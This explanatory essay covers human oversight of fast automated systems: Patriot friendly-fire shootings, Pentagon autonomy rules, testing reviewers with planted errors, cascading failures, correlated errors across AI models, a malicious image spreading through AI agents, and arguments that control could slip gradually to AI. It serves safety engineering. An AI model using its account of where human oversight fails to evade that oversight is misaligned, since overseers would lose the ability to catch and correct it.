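Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies objects on radar by their speed, height and path, using rules that engineers wrote. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member approves each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires at threats unless the crew stops it.

Automatic mode exists because missiles can arrive faster than a crew can approve launches. Suppose a missile travelling at 1,500 metres a second appears 75 km away. It will arrive in 50 seconds, and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, so the crew has 30 seconds to decide. If each approval takes 10 seconds, the crew can approve three launches in that time, but approving launches against eight missiles arriving together would take 80 seconds.

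During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply, probably because the equipment had failed. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

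Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its inquiry, published in 2004, that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The classification criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also too broad. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

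The crew therefore had enough time for a human decision, but little training in how to use that time. Waiting was still a hard choice, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

A day later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a radar was tracking the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar and hit it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers told the crew to make the launchers ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. In principle, the crew could still have vetoed the launch, but they did not realise they needed to.

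The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If one sortie in 10,000 looked like an attack, there would be about four false alarms and nine real ones. At one in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, more than four-fifths of the total. If every alarm in training represents a real attack, crews do not learn to expect false ones.

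The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootings for the Army, warned in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at monitoring an automatic system and intervening at the right moment. He also criticised training that relied on routine drills and did not build the expertise to judge when the system was wrong. Giving the crew a specific check to make before firing, such as asking another radar crew what they see, would be more useful than adding a button to press, which would not have fixed these problems.

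### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement may come when a commander decides where, when and against what to activate a system, so a person need not approve each shot.

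The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. A system must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, a requirement directly relevant to the F/A-18 shooting.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can trigger a new review. An exemption covers systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that leave little time or come in large numbers. The system must be operator-supervised, meaning a person can intervene to stop it, and it must target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery defending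 a base in automatic mode seems to qualify.

This exemption makes sense because requiring approval for every launch would defeat the purpose of such a system. But it covers the situations where supervision is least likely to work, so the tests should measure whether an operator can stop a wrong engagement in time.

The January 2023 text of the rules was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year thereafter, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. That deadline fell in early September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 one. CSIS wants the definitions to cover the software that links finding a target to striking it, since such software can shape a decision even if a person gives the final order. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons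 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms. People often confuse semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, with operator-supervised weapons, which select their own.

### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but quotes no agreement on military decisions.

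Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's wording would probably allow automatic missile defence, since a single interception is hardly a major operation. It also does not specify what the person must know or how much time they must have to decide, so an officer who approved a computer's plan in five seconds would arguably be "involved". In 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle is easier to interpret because it specifies which decision it covers.

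### Choosing the form of oversight

| Form of oversight | When the time budget permits it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The person can understand and answer every proposal before the last time to decide | No refusals; answers faster than anyone could read |
| Veto | Even the slowest trained operator can stop the action before it takes effect | Vetoes come too late, or staff don't know that an action is pending |
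| Handle exceptions | The system can stay safe until a person has understood the problem | Calls queue up, or serious events occur without a call |
| Set limits beforehand | Always, because people decide in advance | The system often runs at its limits; staff widen them but never tighten them |
| Audit afterwards | Always, but one bad action must be tolerable or reversible | Reviews fall behind, or the same fault keeps returning |

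Human approval suits slow decisions with few proposals. A reviewer who never refuses a proposal is suspect only if some proposals should have been refused. If 1% of proposals are wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that 600 in a row are all good is about 1 in 400, so a reviewer who approved all 600 almost certainly missed an error. If only one proposal in 10,000 is wrong, a careful reviewer would probably approve all 600 too, so the only way to check whether the reviewer is paying attention is to plant errors.

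Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that the GridOptions approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators have to compare several options rather than accept a single answer. Comparing options takes longer, so the approach is better suited to relieving an overloaded power line than to intercepting an incoming missile.

A veto requires less work from the operator than approval, but it means the system treats silence as consent. A silent operator may be asleep, confused or looking at another screen. If a missed veto could be disastrous, the system should require approval whenever there is time.

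Exception handling depends on the system detecting when it needs help. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed power-grid assistant that sends an alarm in advance when its confidence is low, so that the operator does not have to take over suddenly. Such an alarm would not help when the system is confident but wrong, as in the misclassification of the Tornado. Many requests for help can also arrive at once, as they did from Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

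When there are only seconds to act, people can still set limits beforehand. A commander might allow automatic fire only in a certain area, for the next hour, and only at objects that fly faster and more steeply than any aircraft. These limits would probably have protected the Tornado, but they might not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. The limits should therefore also require confirmation from an independent sensor where possible.

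Mussi and colleagues describe a similar role for railway supervisors, who review the performance of a highly automated rescheduling system and then adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. This role combines limits with audits. In air defense, an audit can reveal that the system has been misclassifying friendly aircraft without firing on them. The commander then has a reason to tighten the limits before anyone is hurt, although an audit cannot call back an interceptor that has already been launched.

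### Testing the overseers

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors for them to catch. Airport security software already does this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, and it tells the screener straight afterwards that the image was a test. An operator of an AI system can likewise insert faulty proposals, as long as a separate safeguard stops any that the reviewer approves from taking effect.

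If a reviewer catches all of 30 planted errors, their miss rate could still be as high as about 10% under the 3/*n* rule. Supporting a claim that reviewers catch 99% of errors would take about 300 planted errors with no misses. The errors should also be rare, since Wolfe's experiment suggests that people are better at catching errors when they see many. At one planted error per 100 proposals, 300 errors require 30,000 proposals, or 50 shifts for a reviewer who handles 600 per shift. A team of reviewers can share this testing if the claim is about the team.

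Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. The airport method reduces this problem by revealing each test immediately. An operator should also track how often reviewers reject good proposals, because a sharp rise after testing starts may mean that reviewers have become too suspicious.

Drills with the automation off show whether people can still do the task. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea is "laughable", giving them simulator practice. In 2013 the FAA similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when their workload is low. Manual practice is safest in quiet periods, but it doesn't then show whether staff could cope with normal traffic, so a simulator has to cover busy periods and rare faults. For air defence crews,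 the simulator should show mostly friendly aircraft and some false alarms, and the scoring should count friendly aircraft shot down as well as missiles missed.

Operators cannot practise responding to faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching them general problem-solving strategies. She also points out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

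Limiting the alerts each person receives keeps the work within human capacity. EEMUA, an industry association that publishes a widely used alarm guide, considers an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes very likely acceptable in steady operation. This may still be too many if each one is urgent. Suppose alerts arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, and each takes three minutes to resolve. The chance that another arrives while the operator is busy is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. To cut that chance to 5%, alerts would have to average about one an hour. The limit should therefore depend on how long an alert can safely wait, and staff need a plan for when alerts exceed it, such as slowing the system down.

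Timing of the return to manual operation should start at the alarm and end once staff have kept the system within normal limits for a set period. Stopping at the first keystroke would repeat the mistake of timing a driver only until they touch the wheel. Drills should be unannounced and include night shifts and new employees. If 60 representative drills all finish within the time budget, the 3/*n* rule excludes only failure rates above about 5%. A single slow drill is a reason to investigate, because a real emergency may well occur under equally poor conditions.

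### Is a nominal overseer worse than none?

Ben Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm, because people often cannot do the checking the rules expect and their presence makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

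A weak human overseer can make a system slightly safer when added to other safeguards, but much less safe when the company relies on them instead of a better safeguard. Suppose an algorithm issues ten dangerous commands a year and a runtime filter would block 90% of them, leaving one. The company skips the filter because it assumes that a supervisor will catch 90%, but the supervisor catches only 20%, so eight dangerous commands get through. If the company had used both the filter and the supervisor, and the two worked independently, only 0.8 a year would get through.

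Supervisors also block safe commands. Suppose ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and a supervisor blocks two of them along with 0.1% of the safe ones. The supervisor then blocks about ten safe commands to prevent two dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if a mistaken stop only delays a train, but not if it stops an interceptor and lets a missile through. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

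These results do not justify removing people from every fast system. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. He had several minutes, knew that the system was new and thought it odd that an attack would involve only five missiles. An overseer without time, independent information or knowledge of how the system fails has little chance of doing the same.

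Green and Elish are therefore right about nominal overseers, but the remedy is to measure what overseers can do. If tests show that operators cannot stop a bad action in time, the design should not rely on them to do so, and the company should move them to work where they have time, such as setting limits or reviewing past decisions. Responsibility should also move from these operators to the people in charge. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum says that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting its obligations when they use AI. Holding commanders accountable is fairer than blaming an operator who had ten seconds to respond, because commanders can change the rules, the training and the number of people on duty.

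## How failures spread once people have given up control

When operators have no time to step in, the harm from a fault depends on how far it spreads before something stops it. A cascade is a failure that causes other parts to fail in turn, and engineers can trace much of its likely path in advance.

### Tracing a failure before it happens

The tracing takes four steps:

1. List everything each controller needs in order to work, such as power, communications, position data, software updates and people.
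2. Mark each item that more than one controller needs.
3. Find out what each controller does if an item vanishes, arrives late or is wrong.
4. Treat each of these reactions as a new event, and follow the effects until they die out or return to a part that has already failed.

Suppose a fire at a substation cuts the power in part of an imaginary city.

| Part | What it loses | What it does | What happens next |
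|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Power | Go dark | Driverless taxis stop and ask for help |
| Phone masts | Power | Run on batteries for four hours | Taxis lose contact once the batteries are empty |
| Driverless taxis | Working lights, then contact | Wait in the road | Traffic jams form |
| Grid repair crew | Clear roads | Arrives late | The power stays off for longer |

The failure can then delay repairs to the power supply, where it started. If the roads are clear and the crew can restore power within three hours, the masts stay up. If stopped taxis delay the crew by two hours, the masts fail an hour before the power returns, and every taxi in the area loses contact. Bigger batteries would break this loop, as would taxis that can pull over by themselves.

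A map or wiring diagram is a poor guide to where a failure will spread. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) describes simulated overloads that jump to distant parts of a network. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) accounts for such jumps with a graph that links power lines whose outages tend to follow one another, whether or not the lines touch. Engineers can apply the same idea to other systems by searching incident records for failures that often occur in sequence.

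### One fault shared by every unit

A common-cause failure needs a shared cause and something that exposes several units to it. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) calls the second element a coupling mechanism. For example, the cause might be a software bug and the coupling mechanism an update that every unit installs on the same night.

The usual way to estimate the risk is the β-factor model. It has become the de facto standard because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. If each unit fails at a rate λ, and a share β of its failures come from a fault that affects all units, then

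rate at which the whole fleet stops = β × λ.

Suppose each of 1,000 units fails once in 1,000 hours and β is 1%. The whole fleet then stops once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.

Independent failures would practically never put many units out of service at once. If each repair takes an hour, an average of one of the 1,000 units is out at any moment. The chance that ten or more are out is about 1 in 9 million, and the chance that all 1,000 are out is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

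The number of units does not appear in the formula, so adding more identical units does not reduce the risk of a total stoppage. The fleet's maintenance record also does little to help estimate that risk, because staff would repair about 99,000 individual breakdowns for every time the whole fleet stopped. The result depends heavily on β, which is often a guess. Maintenance records from oil and gas plants have given higher values of β than many standard data sources. At a β of 10%, the fleet would stop about every 14 months.

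### Do different AI models fail together?

A company might try to lower β by using AI models from different developers. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions, the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

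Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may agree because some questions are hard for all of them. When they adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard, and the adjustment hides the weakness. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the leading commercial models agree because the questions are hard or because the models share a weakness.

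The distinction matters less for safety than it seems. Suppose two models are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If instead all the errors fall in the hardest tenth of cases, where each model is wrong half the time independently of the other, both are wrong in 2.5% of all cases. That is ten times as many, even though the models fail together only because the cases are hard. An operator that uses one model to check another needs to know how often both fail on the actual control task, and exam questions cannot provide that figure.

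### Overload passed to the neighbours

When one part of a network fails, the others may have to carry its load. Suppose ten servers share their work equally and each can carry 20% more than its normal load. If one fails, the load on the other nine rises by 11%, which they can handle. If two fail, the load on the other eight rises by 25%, and they all fail. More generally, if *k* of *n* equal servers fail, each survivor needs spare capacity of at least *k*/(*n* − *k*) of its normal load.

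Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied this in networks whose parts carry very different loads. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path, and each node's load is the number of paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

C = (1 + α) × L,

where *L* is its initial load and α is its spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new paths, and any node pushed above its capacity fails too.

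At an α of 0.2, removing the most heavily loaded node disabled or cut off more than 3,000 nodes in a network of 5,000. Removing a random node usually did little. Networks in which every node had three links did not collapse either way, even at an α of 0.05. In a map of the western US grid, losing one heavily loaded node could break up more than half the network even if every node had twice the capacity it normally needed.

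Electricity divides among all available routes according to their resistance and other electrical properties, rather than following the shortest path. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) therefore compared measures of network shape with a simulation of power flows in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. Removing the ten busiest nodes caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes, so Motter and Lai were right that heavily loaded nodes matter. But the share of generators that became unreachable poorly predicted the size of a particular blackout. The correlation of 0.477 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

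Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, used a more realistic model of the US and southern Canadian grid and checked the model's cascade sizes against outage records. Well below 1% of lines were vulnerable under any given condition. About 2% of the links between sites accounted for 85% of the direct failures, which suggests that strengthening a few lines could prevent many cascades. But the same initial fault could have no effect on one day and cause a large cascade on another, so a grid that survives a fault once may not survive it again.

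### What outage records show

Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, studied how cascades grow using 10,942 power line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. Dobson grouped the outages by time into 6,687 cascades and found that the probability of a cascade having exactly *k* rounds of failures was roughly proportional to 1/*k*³. A simple model of a cascade would instead give each round the same chance of causing another.

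Under this formula, a cascade has a 17% chance of continuing after the first round, 38% after the second and 52% after the third. The formula implies that about one cascade in 200 reaches ten rounds overall, and one in 27 during storms. If the chance of continuing had stayed at 17%, only about one in 10 million would.

A long record of small cascades can therefore make a grid look safer than it is if engineers assume a constant chance of spread. It is also easier to stop a cascade early, before its chance of continuing rises. However, Dobson counted outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, so these figures do not prove that each outage caused the next. Two unrelated lightning strikes could appear as two rounds of the same cascade.

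### Two networks that need each other

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this by pairing every node in one network with a node in another. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. When some nodes fail, their partners fail too. This cuts off other nodes in the second network, whose partners in the first network then fail, and so on.

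If a fraction *p* of nodes survive the initial fault and each node has *a* random links on average, the fraction *P* still working at the end satisfies

P = p × (1 − e^(−aP))².

For a single network the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, a single network keeps some working core until 75% of its nodes have failed. The paired networks collapse when about 39% have failed. Just before that point 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do. A single network would still have 54% of its nodes working after the same initial loss. Operators of two such networks would get little warning, because performance drops suddenly.

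Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They connected a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communication network that a control centre used to measure overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed. They then disabled 5% of the nodes at random and compared three designs:

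- The communication equipment has reliable batteries. More connections between the networks made the grid more robust.
- The communication equipment may fail when its local power supply does. More connections still helped.
- Generators and customers disconnect immediately when their communication node fails. More connections made the grid more fragile.

The model by Buldyrev and colleagues leaves out the communication network's benefits, so it can only show the harm the network does. Korkali and colleagues consider their third design unrealistic for power grids because industry standards discourage it. The design is more plausible in other systems, since Baidu's taxis in Wuhan may have stopped in the road because they lost their connection. Both results come from simulations, but Korkali and colleagues include the physics and controls that determine whether a real cascade continues. Their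 work is a good reason to examine the third step of the tracing method closely.

### Controllers that react to one another

Controllers can also cause a failure when no part has broken. Suppose *N* groups of home batteries all measure the same power shortage *x*, and each group supplies a fraction *g* of it. If they act at the same moment, the remaining shortage is

x′ = (1 − Ng) × x.

Suppose the shortage is 100 MW and each group corrects 10% of what it measures. Ten groups acting at once remove it exactly. Twenty-five groups supply 250 MW, creating a 150 MW surplus. They then cut 375 MW, which leaves a 225 MW shortage, and the swings keep growing. This happens whenever *Ng*, the number of groups times the fraction each corrects, is more than 2, although each group would be harmless alone. If the 25 groups instead acted one after another, each measuring what was left, the shortage would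 shrink to about 7 MW. Staggering reactions can therefore be as valuable as improving each controller.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that learned controllers can make such loops harder to predict because they also adapt to one another. For example, Q-learning reliably finds the best strategy for a single learner under modest conditions, but several learners with different goals can cycle through strategies as they respond to one another. Most of this research uses small, abstract games, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic behaviour of this kind among the most advanced AI systems.

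The flash crash of 2010 is evidence that trading algorithms can form a feedback loop, but it does not confirm any particular model of one. The battery formula, for instance, predicts swings that grow forever, whereas prices began to recover after a five-second pause. A realistic market model would have to include traders who leave, buyers who return and exchanges that halt trading. Firms keep their algorithms secret, so researchers can rarely check such a model in detail.

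### What changes when people no longer run the task

These kinds of cascade are possible in systems that people run, but automation can make them worse in several ways.

Failures can spread faster once people have given up control. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one malicious image spread through a network of up to a million AI agents as they exchanged messages. The number of steps this took grew with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles at each step, one infected agent becomes a million in 20 steps, which could take less than a minute.

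Automation also makes reactions more alike. Human drivers make many different mistakes at a dark traffic light, but when 1,000 cars run the same software, a poor response to an unusual situation affects all of them at once, as in San Francisco's blackout.

Software usually cannot improvise a repair outside the actions its designers allowed. Amazon's engineers understood their system well enough to end part of its 2025 outage with a fix they had no established procedure for. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, warn that AI may condition people not to understand the grid it depends on. They suggest that automatic control of high-consequence actions may need a fallback and conditions for manual operation.

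Recovery takes longer once people have lost the relevant skills. Suppose a service that people run by hand fails four times a year, for two hours each time. Automation reduces this to one failure a year, but the remaining staff need 12 hours to restore the service. Failures fall by 75%, but the time customers lose rises by 50%, from eight hours a year to 12. Skills can start to decline even before the handover, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), because companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill that they expect a machine to take over.

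### Automation also stops failures, and people also spread them

The same speed can help contain a failure, as when protection relays disconnect a damaged line. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) presents an automatic response for a grid and its communication network. It first identifies the failures that are unavoidable because parts have lost their physical connections. It then redistributes power so that the remaining communication equipment keeps running and no line overloads. People could hardly do these calculations while lines were failing. In many simulated scenarios, the automatic response came close to the best possible result.

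People can also cause a cascade without any algorithm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the classic example of a bank run. Customers withdraw their money because they believe the bank will fail, and the withdrawals make it fail even if it was sound. Each customer's reaction to the others is sensible, as is the reaction of each group of batteries.

A system therefore does not necessarily become safer when people take back control. The grid models cannot show whether it does, because they represent operators crudely or leave them out. Hines and colleagues, for instance, use one simple balancing procedure to represent both operators and automatic controls. A fairer comparison would give trained operators and the automatic controller the same simulated faults and measure how far each fault spreads and how long recovery takes.

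### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and each event quickly leads to the next, with little slack for recovery. Adding safety devices may not help, because they create more interactions. The collision at Joo Koon fits this description, since it arose from protections in two signalling systems that worked badly together.

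High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and an electricity company, where serious accidents were rarer than expected for such dangerous work. They credited constant training, spare capacity, staff who reported small mistakes, and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency.

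Both theories are hard to test. Perrow did not say how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period cannot refute his theory. The other researchers chose organisations with good records, and those records may partly reflect luck. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found enough near misses to favour Perrow.

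Handing control to software weakens the case for high reliability, because most explanations of that reliability depend on skilled people. A company that replaces its controllers with software cannot claim the safety record those controllers built. Perrow's advice to loosen coupling still applies, but the Polish grid simulations show that it needs refining, because a connection that carries measurements can stop a cascade, while one that shuts a part down when the signal disappears can spread it.

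### The argument that control could slip away gradually

Some AI safety researchers worry about a slower process, in which people lose the ability to change course without any single accident. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines companies handing their management to AI systems because companies that do so grow faster. These companies increasingly trade with one another until nobody understands the economy well enough to direct it, and it eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. Stopping one company achieves little, because a competitor takes over its role.

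Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. If AI replaces that labour, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, and strikes lose their force. Companies that keep close human oversight may lose to those that don't. The effects also reinforce one another, since companies that gain economic power can use it to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

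Hammond and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its owner wants is not enough, because owners may have conflicting interests and small errors can add up across a network. They recommend testing systems together, releasing updates gradually and using a variety of models. For the most important systems, they suggest that regulators might require pauses or prevent all the models from updating at the same time.

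Jedlička replies that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening, organise and fight back, and technology has rarely developed without such conflict. China's suspension of new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage is a small example. But authorisations resumed within about three months, before Baidu had publicly explained the cause of the stoppage, so a backlash does not necessarily lead to a lasting correction.

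Regulation also addresses Critch's point about competition. A company that pauses alone may lose business, but a market-wide trading halt stops every firm at once, so none loses customers by complying. This works best where one authority regulates all the competitors, as on a stock exchange but not among satellite operators or across the world economy.

The evidence for a gradual loss of control over whole societies is still mostly theoretical, but a regulator can measure whether people are losing control of a single task by requiring manual drills every year and comparing the results. If a railway's staff could run 60% of its trains by hand one year and only 20% five years later, switching off the automatic system would stop 80% of the trains instead of 40%, even if the railway had had no accidents.

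## Building the safety case and getting it approved

Anyone who wants to put an algorithm in charge of a coordination task has to persuade someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or a board, that it is safe enough. The safety case sets out the argument and evidence so that others can check them.

Suppose a city has 60 ambulances and receives 200,000 emergency calls a year, 20,000 of them life-threatening. People answer the calls and judge how urgent they are. A learned controller then chooses which ambulance to send, and a fixed-rule safety layer checks each command. Human dispatchers handle only the exceptions.

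### Defining the task and its limits

The city first states the conditions under which the controller may work. For example, it might require at least 40 ambulances on duty, no more than 80 calls an hour, and vehicle positions less than 30 seconds old. Outside these limits, a fixed rule sends the nearest free ambulance. If the positions are missing, dispatchers choose by hand.

Each limit must be something the system can measure. "Normal weather", for example, has to be defined in terms such as wind speed and snow depth. The UN's automated driving rules similarly require carmakers to specify road types, weather and lighting, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

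### Finding hazards when nothing is broken

Many older methods of finding hazards start from a part that fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents in which every part may work as designed. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here, a patient could die because no ambulance is on its way to a life-threatening call.
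2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. It should include call handlers, crews and hospitals as well as the software.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Look for the causes of each unsafe command, such as position reports that arrive late.

The third step uses four standard questions.

| How could the command be unsafe? | Ambulance example |
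|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The system wrongly records that an ambulance is already on its way |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The last ambulance in a district goes to a sprained ankle |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A crew is diverted before another has accepted its patient |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A crew stays on standby at a fire after everyone is safe |

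The method is well suited to finding unsafe interactions. Suppose hospitals report their queues every 15 minutes and one reports a very short queue. The controller sends the next ten patients there, and all ten crews have to wait outside. A sixth of the fleet is now unavailable, although each choice was correct given the latest report. The remedy is to count the ambulances already heading for each hospital.

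STPA does not give probabilities, and analysts can find problems only in the control structure they have drawn. If they leave out the neighbouring city's ambulance service, they will probably miss conflicts with it.

London's ambulance service had a failure of this kind in October 1992, when it introduced computerised dispatch. The software needed nearly perfect information about each ambulance's location and status, which it did not get. It sent the wrong vehicles, or sent several to one call. Callers who were kept waiting rang again, which added to the load. The official inquiry found that the system had not failed in a technical sense on the first two days and had largely done what its designers intended.

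### Setting a target

The target should be a number that the city can measure. For example, the city could define a serious error as a dispatch decision that makes a life-threatening call wait at least two minutes longer than necessary. If human dispatchers make such an error on one in 200 of these calls, or 100 a year, the city might require the new system to halve that to one in 400, or 50 a year.

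An average for the whole city could hide poor service in one district. But supporting the same claim for a district with 1,000 life-threatening calls a year would take more than a year, because the 3/*n* rule requires 1,200 calls without a serious error. The city may have to rely on simulation for that district and say so in the safety case.

### Matching the evidence to the controller

| Controller | Most suitable evidence | What it may miss |
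|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Proof that no input produces a forbidden command, plus tests of the installed equipment | Wrong assumptions about the physical world |
| Optimiser | A separate check of every finished plan, plus tests in which the search runs out of time | Limits that nobody wrote down |
| Learned controller | Simulation and field data from within the stated limits | Situations missing from the data |
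| AI agent | Permissions enforced outside the agent, plus attempts to break them | Harmful combinations of permitted commands |

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers and other specialists, is stricter about agents. It rules out generative AI for autonomous control where the consequences of failure are high, and requires a human "command broker" to make the final decision. Its reason is that such a model can respond differently to the same input. This makes testing difficult, but removing the randomness would not be enough, because the model could still give the same wrong answer every time. A safety layer limits the harm whether the errors vary or repeat. The briefing describes one used with older digital equipment, which engineers surrounded with a simple logic device that they could test fully.

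To test the learned ambulance controller, the city can replay past calls in simulation, then run the controller in the background while human dispatchers make the decisions. But during the background run, the ambulances' positions result from the dispatchers' choices. Once the controller is in charge, each of its own choices affects which ambulances are free for the next call, so the city also needs data from live operation, starting in one district.

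If the controller makes at most 12 serious errors on 8,000 life-threatening calls, the city can be 95% confident that the controller's true rate of serious errors is below one in 400. Collecting 8,000 such calls across the whole city takes about five months. A controller with a true rate of one in 800 would pass this test about four times in five.

### The ambulance case in outline

The top claim is that the whole dispatch system, including its fallback, makes a serious error on no more than one in 400 life-threatening calls. It rests on three sub-claims.

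| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety layer blocks every command that breaks its rules, such as taking an ambulance off a life-threatening call without a replacement | Proof of the logic; forbidden commands sent to the installed system | One forbidden command reaching a crew |
| The learned controller stays within the target in normal operation | Simulation, background running and 8,000 live calls | 29 or more serious errors on those calls |
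| Staff and the fixed rule can take over without exceeding the year's allowance of 50 serious errors | Unannounced drills, including some without position data | Drills showing that expected outages would exceed the allowance |

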